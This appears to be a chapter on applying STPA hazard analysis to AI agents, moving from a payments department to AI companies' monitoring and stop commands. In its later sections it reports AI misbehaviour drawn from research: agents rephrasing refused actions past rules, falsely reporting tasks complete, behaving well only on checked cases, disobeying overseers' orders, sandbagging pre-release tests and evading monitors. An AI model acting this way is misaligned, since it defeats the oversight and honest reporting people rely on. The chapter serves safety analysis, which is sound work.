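If a forged letter redirected one supplier's money, the rest of the 150 payments are unaffected. But if the IT team wrongly marked the whole register as verified, any of the payments could be going to the wrong account, and the manager would not know which.

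Suppose the manager decides that at most five more payments may leave after an alert. Five payments take 5 × 20 = 100 seconds, which gives the first requirement:

- R-1: The department must stop all releases within 100 seconds of an alert. [UCA-5, H-1]

(The payment that set off the alert has already gone, so the total is six.)

The manager cannot satisfy R-1 by reading alerts more often. Even if the manager read and judged every alert instantly, 15 payments would go out during the five minutes the halt takes. A program has to start the halt, and the halt has to work faster.

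The other option is to hold payments back:

- R-2: The department must hold every payment for longer than the longest delay between an alert and a working halt, and a halt must also stop the payments on hold. [UCA-5, H-1]

The program would then have to check each payment when the hold begins, while there is still time to stop it. With a hold of one hour, 180 payments would be waiting at any moment on a busy day. The delay does little harm if invoices arrive well before they are due, but the payment for an invoice due today must enter the hold at least an hour before the bank's deadline.

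A one-hour hold is long enough only while the manager is at work. If an alert arrives at seven in the evening, the hold will end before anyone reads it. R-2 therefore needs another clause stating that the hold on a payment may not end while an alert about that payment is unanswered.

Slowing the payments would also limit the damage, but the agent could release only one every ten minutes if no more than five were to go out in 50 minutes. That is 48 in an eight-hour day, compared with 1,440 at the busy rate. A better compromise is to hold only payments to accounts that have changed in the past month. This would have caught the payment to the fraudster posing as Meyer, but not a fault in the whole register, so the company might want the automatic halt as well.

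### From scenarios to tests

Each scenario can produce a requirement, a test of it before the system goes into use, and a check that runs afterwards.

| Scenario | Requirement | Test | Check in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager takes a warning of fraud for a misspelt name | Warnings about unconfirmed accounts must look different from warnings about names | Give staff a mixture and count how many they sort correctly | Count the dismissed warnings that later prove genuine |
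| The register shows "verified" for a number that nobody has confirmed | The register must clear the mark whenever the number changes | Change a number and try to pay it | Refuse a release if the number has no record of confirmation |
| The halt order waits behind the payments agent's other work | A halt must block the connection to the bank without going through the agent | Order a halt at month-end volume and time the last release | Raise an alarm if a payment leaves more than 100 seconds after an alert |
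| The bank has already accepted a file of payments | A halt must also cancel payments that the bank has not yet made | Order a halt with a file waiting in the bank's test system | Compare the bank's list with the list of halted payments |

The test has to recreate the conditions in the scenario. A halt tested with nothing in the payments agent's queue would pass, but the result would prove very little. Analysts should also record which scenario and hazard each test traces back to, so that they know which tests to repeat when the company changes the halt.

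### Automatic checks on an agent's tools

Some requirements can become rules that a program enforces each time an agent tries to use a tool. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, published in January 2026, proposes a way to derive such rules from STPA. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in its email to colleagues, reveals what the appointment is for, even though no attacker is involved and each tool works as it should.

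An adapted version of STPA leads to two requirements: notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending when an event changes. A language model might not follow these, so the next step is to restate them in terms of data and tool calls. Each call to the email tool must exclude anything private to people other than the recipient, including information derived from private data. Each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee.

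The proposal sorts such rules into four groups, which would also suit the payments department:

| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Payments department |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | Private details going into an email | A release to an account number that nobody has confirmed |
| Always require | An email to each attendee after a change | Clearing the "verified" mark after a change of number |
| Allow without asking | The first notice to each attendee | A small payment to an account that has not changed for a year |
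| Ask a person | Including private information | A payment above 10,000 euros, for the account number shown |

A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules, so the agent could not decide to ignore them. The program would need labels showing what each tool can do, whether data is confidential and whether a tool's output is trustworthy. The proposal would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools.

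The researchers tested the idea by formally modelling the system's tools, messages and rules in Alloy, a language whose software searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This is evidence that the rules are consistent with each other and leave the agent able to do its job.

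But the test involved no language model and no real calendar. Nobody had yet built the program that would intercept tool calls, or measured how often it would interrupt users with questions. The search also depended on the labels being correct. In the Meyer case the "verified" label was wrong, and a rule that relied on it would have let the payment through.

Rules can also conflict with each other. One cautious option in the proposal would forbid the agent from sending email after it has listed events. If the agent has to list events to find a clash, it could then never send the notices that another rule requires. Analysts need to check automatic rules for such conflicts, just as they do safety constraints.

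### Dividing the work between people and machines

R-1 does not specify who should stop the payments. Poh, Leveson and Copeland show how to make that kind of choice for an advanced rotorcraft in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach* (2025). They first use STPA to derive the responsibilities that somebody must carry out for the aircraft to fly safely. Then they compare the benefits and drawbacks, for safety and for the pilot, of several ways to divide these responsibilities between the pilot and the automation. Starting with responsibilities keeps the designers from automating whatever is easiest and leaving the pilot with the rest.

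The payments department has four responsibilities in a halt: noticing a bad payment, stopping releases, judging whether the alert is genuine, and resuming releases. The company could divide them in at least three ways.

If the program only notices and the manager does everything else, up to 150 payments leave first. This fails R-1, whatever its other merits.

The program could carry out all four. It would be fast enough, but it would decide when to resume payments using the same records it had used to stop them, so an error in those records could restart payments to a fraudster. The manager would also have little reason to follow what was happening and might be slow to step in when the program made a mistake.

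Alternatively, the program could detect the problem and stop, leaving the manager to decide whether to resume. This can satisfy R-1, and it leaves the manager the decision, where a phone call and common sense help. However, a false alarm stops everything for up to 45 minutes while the manager reads and judges it, with 135 payments waiting. If false alarms are common, the manager will come under pressure to resume without checking properly.

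The third arrangement looks best if the manager sees the account number, the record of confirmation and proof that the halt worked. The analysis can show which arrangement fails a requirement and which new scenarios each one brings, but not how often false alarms will happen. The company should therefore run the program for a month without letting it stop anything and count the false alarms.

### Watching the assumptions

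The 100-second limit is right only while payments leave no faster than one every 20 seconds. If business doubles and one leaves every 10 seconds, a halt that takes 100 seconds will let ten out, even though nothing has broken and the halt still passes its old test.

In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes that organisations record the assumptions behind their safety measures and watch for signs that those assumptions are failing. She calls these signs leading indicators. Some measures, such as a cap on the rate of payments, keep an assumption true, while others, such as a way to block payments at the bank, prepare for its failure. The organisation should also name in advance the changes that will require a new analysis, and keep checking for unforeseen ones.

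Each indicator needs four things: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. For the payments department, some would be:

| Assumption | How to check | When | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments leave at most once every 20 seconds | Measure the shortest gap between releases | Daily | Cap the rate; recalculate R-1 |
| The manager reads alerts within 30 minutes | Compare the times of alerts and replies | Weekly | Name a deputy; lengthen the hold |
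| The records agent phones before marking an account as verified | Compare its reports with the phone system's log | Weekly, and after every update of the model | Stop changes to bank details; find out why |
| Staff send large invoices to the reviewer | Look for pairs of invoices from one supplier just below the limit | Monthly | Shorten the reviewer's queue; review the limit |

The last row follows Leveson's example from NASA, which set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. One danger was that approvals would take so long that engineers would work around them, so Leveson suggests watching for rising approval times. In the payments department, a colleague tired of waiting could split a 12,000-euro invoice into two for 6,000 to avoid review. The reviewer's queue would grow before the splitting began, giving the manager time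 to act.

This is different from collecting every available figure. Before it lost Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 measurements a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident.

Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, the safety of the airspace depended on the assumptions that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained their pilots to obey the aircraft's collision-avoidance system when it contradicted the controller. But for some time only one controller had been on duty at night, and one airline had long since stopped training its pilots this way. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or the person responsible was not doing it. Checking the rota and the training material would have exposed both problems before the collision.

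An organisation cannot monitor every assumption, so it has to choose which ones to check and how often. Leveson distrusts estimates of probability, partly because several well-known accidents happened in systems where the calculated chance of an accident was one in a billion or less. She proposes that analysts ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, and then rank the indicators by the severity of the related hazards. She accepts that "plausible" brings back some judgement of likelihood. Her approach also leaves a long list, since almost any assumption about an office could fail, and severity cannot separate two assumptions that lead to the same hazard. The payments department has thousands of records of routine events, such as late replies to alerts. Those frequencies are worth using to decide what to check daily and what to check once a year, as long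 as a low frequency is never a reason to stop checking.

Someone also has to act on what the indicators show. An audit of Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, found safety devices out of order two years before the 1984 gas leak, but the company did not make sure that anyone repaired them. When the plant switched off the refrigeration for its most dangerous chemical, it also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, and so lost its early warning. For the payments department, the last column of the table therefore needs a person's name beside each action, and changing an alarm's threshold should require a new analysis.

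## When a controller is a learned model

Engineers who suspect a fault in conventional control software can read the code. On the Mars Polar Lander, they could find the instruction that cut the engines and the variable that recorded a touchdown. A trained model has no such instruction, because its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules that someone wrote. The analyst therefore cannot look up the controller's model of the process it controls, or find a specification of what the controller can do. An update may also replace all those numbers overnight and make the controller act differently in a situation the analysts have already examined.

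*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem with generative models, which it calls instability. Engineers usually rely on a small change in input causing a small change in output, but a slight rewording can change what a generative model does. An agent also reads its own earlier output, and after refusing a forbidden action it may rephrase the action several times until one version gets past the rule. This is a position paper, which gives examples but does not measure how often this happens. Still, if the payments agent rejects one forged letter in a test, the analyst cannot assume that it will reject a reworded copy.

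### Systems that adjust themselves

Safety engineers were already studying controllers that change while they run. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which monitors and adjusts the managed part. They treat the managing part as a controller that can itself give unsafe control actions, whereas most earlier hazard analyses assumed that it would make its adjustments correctly.

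They add one step to STPA, in which the analyst classifies each adjustment by its effect on safety:

- Type 0 does not affect any safety function.
- Type I selects from settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- Type II selects from settings that are each safe only in certain conditions.
- Type III uses settings that nobody could list or prove safe in advance, so the system has to assess them as it runs.

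The type determines what the analyst looks for. Even a Type 0 adjustment can do harm if the monitoring takes processor time that a safety function needs. For Type I, the analyst asks how the system could apply a setting that is not on the safe list. For Type II, the analyst also asks whether the system's information about current conditions is accurate and recent, and for Type III, whether the system will also switch to a safe fallback in time.

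Diemert and Weber found 8 unsafe control actions in a toy water heater, 29 in a wireless sensor network and 45 in an uncrewed underwater vehicle. In one scenario for the sensor network, interference stops some sensors from transmitting. The managing part cannot find a configuration that meets all its conflicting goals, so it changes nothing and a security incident goes unreported. The trials show that the method can be applied to quite different systems, but Diemert and Weber left the question of whether it finds more than ordinary STPA to a controlled comparison.

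An update to a language model is most like Type III, because the vendor cannot show in advance that every response will be safe. However, in the systems these types describe, the managing part stores its information about the world explicitly, so an analyst can check whether an entry is out of date. This is much harder with a trained network.

### Three cases of machine learning

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon examined how much of STPA has to change for machine learning. Their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), is based on three cases with different kinds of model and different roles for people. They first posted it in October 2024 and have since revised it.

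| Case | Model | Person's role | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in preterm infants, Netherlands | Linear regression | A clinician makes the decisions | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes, Canada | Reinforcement learning | Nobody approves individual doses | Regular meetings with two researchers over several months |
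| Images for planning a video | Text-to-image models | An artist uses the model as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. At the time, the sepsis model was running in the background at a Dutch hospital and the insulin controller was still a research project, so neither medical system was treating patients.

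All four steps of STPA carried over to learned models, with some changes. In step one, Rismani and colleagues widened the range of losses and drew the boundaries around the processes of building and using a model. A boundary around the model alone would have been little use, because developers control the data and design but not what the model learns from them.

In step two, a component's place in the hierarchy depends on how people use it. The sepsis alarm is feedback to physicians if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm system controls them and belongs above them in the diagram. The hospital can therefore turn an advisory tool into a controller by changing a policy, without changing the software.

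Step three needed the least change. Most of the unsafe control actions came from malfunctions, poor design decisions, misuse or bad coordination between teams. PHASE extends step four with scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses outgrow its safeguards after retraining, an update or wider adoption. Rismani and colleagues exaggerate when they call these scenarios unique to AI, because the catalyst at Moerdijk also changed over the years while people relied on old tests. A learned model can change much faster, though, and the people who depend on it may not hear about the change.

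### Including the people who build the model

An analyst who cannot read the rule a model has learned can still examine the decisions that shaped it. PHASE therefore extends the control structure back to the people who choose the data and train the model. It includes three control diagrams for each of its three cases, each with a different boundary. For the sepsis model, the diagrams cover preparing the data, developing the model and using it on the ward.

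In the first of these diagrams, the dataset is the controlled process. The controllers are the people who collect the data, the hospital's database manager and the people who process the data. One hazard is that the dataset includes information that exists only because a physician already suspected sepsis. A model trained on it could score well by detecting signs of the physician's suspicion, but it would then be useless for warning of sepsis before anyone suspects it. An accuracy test on similar data would not reveal the problem. In one loss scenario, the data team never consulted physicians about what to collect, so one remedy is to consult them.

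The developer of the insulin controller is also a controller. A developer could choose a reward that favours quick drops in blood glucose over the patient's long-term health, or train the system on simulated patients who all resemble the usual participants in clinical trials. The trained system would then give some people the wrong dose even if the pump and glucose sensor worked perfectly. A maximum dose enforced by the pump would limit the damage without fixing its cause, which is the training.

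The text-to-image case shows how a delay in one team can affect the finished product. A "responsible ML" team sets requirements for filtering the training images, and a product team builds the filters. If the responsible ML team has too many requests to review, its requirements arrive late, and the product team goes ahead with old settings. These may let harmful images through or remove too much material that is not in English. The analysis found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the data, 16 in combining the model with its filters and 9 in an artist's use of the result. Companies publish little about this work, so the diagrams rely partly on assumptions about which team does what. An analyst inside a company could interview the teams instead.

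### Harms that people disagree about

People agree that a plane crash is a loss, but they disagree much more about whether an image generator has done harm if it serves some artists badly or draws mostly one kind of person. In PHASE, analysts consider three categories of loss: traditional safety losses, poor performance, and "sociotechnical" losses, such as loss of privacy, justice or creativity. They identify sociotechnical losses by consulting published lists of algorithmic harms, regulations and the people affected. The final list should have no more than ten losses.

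Others can object to what a list of losses leaves out, though the list does not settle any disagreement. In the text-to-image case, the six losses are losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, drawn from the values of artists, engineers and responsible-AI practitioners. None of them is harm to the person in the picture, even though the analysis identified sexual images made without the subject's consent as a known failure. An unsafe image matters in the analysis only because it affects things like quality and the company's reputation.

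Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that arise from the whole system, take account of social causes and harms, trace a harm to somebody able to reduce it, and keep the analysis current as the model and its uses change. The sepsis case supports the claim about tracing harm, because a wrong diagnosis could result from the data, the model or a physician misunderstanding the alarm, and each needs a different remedy. The claim about keeping the analysis current has the least support, since the study reports no analysis repeated after a model changed. The evidence for all four claims is the researchers' reflection on their own work. They also piloted the guideline with graduate students, mainly to improve it.

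### Finding a policy's limits by experiment

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns observations into actions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, April 2026) adapts STPA for policies whose decisions nobody can break down into readable parts.

Step one stays the same. In step two, the analysts divide the mission into phases instead of drawing a control structure. In step three, they look for unsafe actions in each phase, such as steering away from an obstacle too late or too weakly. They then search for loss scenarios by experiment, adding wind, sensor noise or delays and recording when the policy fails. They use the results to limit where people may use the policy and to change its training. After retraining, they repeat the process.

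The trial used a simulated delivery drone in a forest. Its policy was trained for 20 million time steps and had to keep the drone at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the flight into three phases, which were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. With one tree, the drone succeeded every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9, and 40 per cent at 18. With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent.

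They conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, but their evidence does not support this. The still-air result comes from 20 flights, and a drone that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). More seriously, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree even in still air. It did not crash, but it broke the first safety constraint in the analysis. This is also the best argument for defining the hazards before testing, because the 100 per cent success rate would otherwise have hidden the problem.

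The experiments show that failures become more common in wind, but not why the policy handles wind badly. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for a later paper.

Replacing the control structure with flight phases also leaves people out of the analysis. A wind limit only works if someone measures the wind and has the authority to ground the drone. A better approach would keep an ordinary control structure, with the policy as one of its controllers, and use the flight phases to plan experiments on the policy.

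### Prompts for supervising an AI system

Barrett and colleagues' December 2025 framework keeps the control loop and adds prompts for finding causes that involve AI. The controller is human, and the AI is part of the controlled process. The analyst goes round the loop and considers what could go wrong at each point. Most of the examples below come from their demonstration, which analyses the imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb plots in suspects' chats.

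| Place in the loop | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Are the overseers willing and able to act in time? | They rely on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its mistakes |
| Process model | Do they understand what the AI can do now? | Suspects adopt new code words, and the overseers do not realise that the agent misses them |
| Controlled process | Does the AI have other priorities? | Training taught the agent to value privacy, so it does not flag chats if this would identify someone |
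| Actuators | Could an order fail to take effect? | An AI manipulates the login system so that a genuine overseer looks like an impostor |
| Sensors | Could the AI distort the feedback? | The agent predicts which chats the overseers will check and behaves well only on those |
| Delays | What happens before a change takes effect? | Plotters' messages go unnoticed while new search terms await approval |

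In one scenario from the demonstration that is harder to resolve, the overseers order the agent always to flag a certain term. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the staff with false alarms, so it does not flag the term. When the overseers notice, they force the change through, which makes a real plot easier to miss. But an agent with goals of its own might disobey in the same way, and the overseers could not distinguish the two cases by checking a sample of unflagged chats. Requiring the agent to report any order it has not followed, with its reason, would let the overseers check that reason against the number of false alarms.

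The framework also covers controls that weaken gradually. Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that grow complacent after years without an accident, while the people in charge hold increasingly outdated beliefs about the system. They may relax the rules because nothing has gone wrong, when they have only been lucky. Several weaknesses build up until one event exposes them together. Fixing only the immediate cause of that event leaves the other weaknesses in place, so Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of changes.

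Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply to the agency. But they had written the prompts and invented the agency themselves, so a fairer trial would give the prompts to other analysts with a real system. They also say that the framework covers only a simple control loop in normal operation. Later work is to cover systems with several agents, automated AI controllers and systems that change their own training. In the payments department, the prompts would help an analyst examine the finance manager's supervision of a single agent, but they were not designed for the coordinating agent's supervision of the records agent or for errors that the two agents share.

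### Whether a trained network has a process model

Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as the understanding of the controlled process that it gained from training. Rismani and colleagues suggest that analysts could record changes in a model's latent representation (the way it encodes information internally) as changes in its process model. They also describe a reinforcement learning agent's map of its environment as its process model, and its reward model as its control algorithm. That description fits some systems, but not the delivery drone, whose policy turns sensor readings directly into movements without a separate map. The reward shaped the drone's policy during training, but the drone does not use it to choose actions in flight.

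When the controller is a language model, it is not obvious where its process model is. Suppose the payments agent treats Meyer's new account as verified. The register entry is in the text the agent is working from, which anyone can read. The network's weights hold general knowledge from training, such as what a forged letter tends to look like. This knowledge can be out of date, and Bellay and colleagues note that a model may name a basketball player's old team even when newer information is available. The nearest thing to a belief about this payment is the activity inside the network as it processes the text, which is also the hardest part to interpret. Asking the agent is no substitute for interpreting that activity, because its answer can be wrong. In another of Bellay and colleagues' examples, an agent does only the first and last steps of a five-step task and reports that it completed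 all five.

It is useful to say that a finance manager believed a halt had worked, even though an analyst also cannot read the manager's mind, because the phrase explains what the manager did and predicts what would have changed it. An analyst can test by experiment whether a statement about an agent's beliefs meets the same standard. The analyst first changes only the register entry, from "verified" to "unverified", then restores it and changes only the tone of the supplier's letter. If the agent's decision changes with the entry but not with the tone, "the agent believes that the account is verified" is a good summary of its behaviour, at least within the range of the tests. The summary is misleading if adding the word "urgent" is enough to make the agent pay an unverified account.

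For a language model, "process model" is best understood as an analyst's shorthand for a pattern of behaviour that tests have confirmed. Without those tests, the term can lead the analyst to the wrong cause. A scenario that begins "the agent wrongly believes" suggests that the agent lacked information and that the remedy is better feedback. More feedback would not help if the agent had the correct entry in its context and paid anyway.

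### Requirements that do not depend on beliefs

Nobody can directly test a requirement that the payments agent "must know when an account is unverified". The company can test requirements about what happens to a payment. One is the external block on payments to unconfirmed accounts, and a learned model calls for two more:

- The agent must refuse to pay in a set of test cases that includes many differently worded forged letters.
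- A new version of the model must pass the same tests before it can release money, and the log must record which version made each payment.

The last requirement needs a reliable log. In its analysis of AI-assisted safety tools, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists two relevant hazards: model calls that nobody logs, and results that come from different model versions without anyone being told.

To be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and it would have to repeat them after an update. The result would hold only for letters like those in the tests, but a fraudster can choose the wording and keep trying. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* makes a similar argument against relying on other AI models to screen an agent's actions, since a persistent attacker may need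 to succeed only once. It recommends giving agents narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

Bellay and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from studying human error. Training reduces people's mistakes but never eliminates them, so engineers also design the surrounding system to catch mistakes and limit the harm. An external block does this by stopping payments to unconfirmed accounts. It cannot check whether a letter is genuine, so that judgement still depends on the agent, a phone call or a person.

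A requirement can also cover unexpected abilities. Carlucci and colleagues propose that if a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards were designed for, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This avoids any claim about what the model believes, but it depends on measuring what the model can do. Barrett and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately underperform in tests before release, so the company would not detect the mismatch. The company should therefore give a new version few permissions at first, even if its test results match the old version's.

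## Applying the analysis to companies that run AI agents

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company and its coding agents, looking for who decides which permissions a new model gets and who removes them if the model proves more capable than expected. They had no inside access to any company, so they reconstructed the safeguards from public documents, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and asked what could still go wrong with those safeguards in place. An earlier STPA of an AI developer, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), had found organisational and human causes alongside technical ones.

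### The company and its hazards

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a condition in which people cannot check, undo or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company whose stop command always works but takes a day could therefore have lost control. The definition covers ordinary bugs, weak management and security breaches only if they contribute to that condition.

The boundary is the company itself, and all six losses are the company's own. The study concentrates on two of them, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over code and infrastructure. Its eight hazards are, in plainer words:

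- An AI system has more permissions than its task requires.
- AI-written work goes into use without an effective independent check.
- Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or how independently it works.
- The AI system is working on a problem beyond the range for which anyone has validated it.
- The AI system works faster than the people overseeing it can detect a problem and step in.
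- The AI system influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it.
- The company depends on the AI system in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

A company could reach any of these states through neglect, even with a model that has no goals of its own. At least one of them looks like normal practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the figures that companies have published about their monitoring. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. Other automated tools filter and summarise these, and people then review about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two records per thousand, there must be 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people see at most one in a million. These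 figures cover Anthropic's most-used internal platform and leave out the separate review of code. No company could have people read 50 million records a week, so the third hazard matters mainly as a reason to check what the filters discard.

Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the probability of each step towards a loss of control, as risk analysts do for cyberattacks. They decided against it because there is no agreed breakdown of the steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are too immature to provide the probabilities. There is now more evidence about smaller cases, because Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of real incidents in 2026 that began with agents inside AI companies. A company could use its own incidents to estimate how often its monitors miss something, but they would be of little help in estimating how often a catastrophe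 would follow.

Carlucci and colleagues also set aside FMEA, fault trees and two related diagrams, making the usual STAMP objection that these methods look for broken parts and, except for FMEA, a clear triggering event. They reject HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a process part by part and asks how each could depart from its design. One of their objections is that HAZOP does not allow for an adversary, but they acknowledge later in the paper that FRAM, which they do use, has the same limitation. They did not try any of the rejected methods on their generic company, so the study cannot show what those methods would have missed.

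They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, but for practical reasons they ran all three chosen methods in parallel.

### Safety frameworks as design documents

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) applies STAMP to a system that exists only as a written plan. Cody Fleming developed it in a 2015 MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, to analyse a concept of operations, a document that describes how people intend to run a system. One of STECA's aims is to find unstated assumptions (Fleming, 2015, *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*).

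AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They drew on the companies' safety frameworks, which set out how each company will manage severe risks, and the companies' reports on particular models. They added the legal duties in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. For each control action, they filled in a row with the controller, the action, the controlled process and the feedback, writing "absent" where the sources did not supply an entry. But if a practice was so standard that its absence from the sources would not suggest a company lacked it, they assumed it existed and asked who maintained it.

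The result has 21 rows and 15 controllers, of which five are AI systems, four are infrastructure such as access controls, and six are people or teams. Checking it for incomplete control loops, uncovered responsibilities and poor coordination produced about 50 findings. The sources describe monitoring and code review in some detail, and most of the findings there are about quantities, such as whether a 30-minute delay before human review is short enough for a fast agent. They are much thinner on the decisions above that level:

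| Control action | Controller in the sources | Feedback in the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date | Absent | Absent |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | Absent | Absent |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model if confidence in it drops | Absent | Absent |
| Report incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | Absent | The incident itself |
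| Decide on scaling, including how widely to deploy a model | Executive safety officer | Absent |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | Absent |

The first four actions have no named executor. Two of them, the risk assessment and the incident reports, are duties that SB 53 places on the company, but an outsider cannot tell who inside it does the work or what information that person receives.

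The second pattern in the findings is that rules have no named author. The sources describe four mechanisms that enforce rules on agents (access controls, a list of permitted commands, automated tests of security-critical code, and restricted environments for running agents), but they do not identify who writes the rules for any of them. A series of small exceptions can loosen a rule a great deal, and code reviewers may miss this because they look at one change at a time. Someone who owned the list of permitted commands could catch it by comparing this month's list with last year's.

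Carlucci and colleagues also report that, according to the sources, a named officer can widen deployment by allowing a model into use before its audit, but nobody has matching authority to narrow it. Their table only partly supports this. In the row on scaling, the same officer may "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys a model. No one, however, has the authority to pause a model already in use when something looks wrong. This gap is smaller than the one described in the paper's text, but it would matter most in an emergency. The table also shows a problem that the paper gives less attention. The officer can let an unaudited model into use, but the sources describe no feedback to the officer on how the trial is going.

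All of this evidence is about published documents, and companies can and do narrow deployment without publishing who decides it. In July 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quoted an OpenAI employee who wrote that the company had taken down a popular internal system for further testing, even though this slowed its own work. Somebody at OpenAI evidently had the authority to do that. The gap in the documents still matters, because a regulator cannot check whether that person would hear about the next problem, or whether someone with a deadline could overrule them.

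The study combines documents from several companies into one generic company. This makes the gaps in its table more convincing, because a cell stays empty only if none of the sources fills it. The completed rows are less convincing, since a cell may describe the practice of only one company. The generic company therefore probably looks better organised than any real one. A separate table for each company would be more useful to a regulator.

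Carlucci and colleagues then compared the documents' requirements with outside evidence, including research and whistleblowers' accounts. They classed each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and treated every "unknown" as something the company should disclose. They do not report how many requirements fell into each class, so readers cannot tell how often the evidence contradicted the documents. At least one of the gaps remained months later. Pistillo and colleagues report in November 2026 that senior people still make the most consequential decisions, but that it remains unclear which decisions companies will commit to reserving for humans. Anthropic was considering requiring human approval for some decisions but had not said which.

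### A stop command that comes too late

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and an AI coding agent. The team and the engineer can each stop the agent. The team can also replace its output with a more trusted model's, and the engineer can instruct it and change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands. The researchers identified 22 unsafe control actions from these seven control actions.

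The paper's main example is that the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The analysis links four general causes to this:

- The team knows that it should act, but the company's procedure for deciding takes too long.
- The warning exists but reaches the team late or not at all.
- The warning reaches the team among so many routine messages that nobody notices it.
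- The command works, but other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output.

These need different remedies. The first needs permission to stop an agent before an investigation is complete. A better monitor would help with the second and perhaps the third. The fourth needs a way to trace and undo what the agent has already released.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which procedure or investigation seems to have caused most of the delay in stopping an agent. The monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. About nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began. OpenAI's monitoring was faster than the 30 minutes given in Carlucci and colleagues' sources, so a company can meet its published figure for review and still be slow to stop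 an agent. The case shows that the scenario is realistic, though a single incident that a company chose to publish may not be typical. A company could use its own records to work out how much an agent does during such a delay, such as how many payments leave before it is halted.

The study's table links the late stop command to three hazards but mistakenly omits the sixth, which is that the AI system works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. That speed is what makes a late stop dangerous. An engineer following the links from the sixth hazard would miss the late stop command. The mistake is easy to correct, and it is a good reason for someone other than the analysts to check the links.

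If two controllers can stop the agent, each may assume that the other is dealing with the harm and do nothing, as in one of the study's scenarios. A rule that whoever notices the harm first must stop the agent and then tell the other would remove the need to settle whose job it is, but it would also cause more unnecessary stops. In another of the study's scenarios, an unnecessary stop makes people less willing to order or obey the next one.

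A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which Carlucci and colleagues checked. A separate instance of the model then grouped them into 35 general scenarios. In ten of these, a controller has correct information but still decides badly. The controller may, for example, trust the agent because it has done well before, fear the personal consequences of stopping it, or lack the expertise to recognise a problem. Carlucci and colleagues advise treating the listed scenarios as candidates, because using a language model can affect which scenarios get considered.

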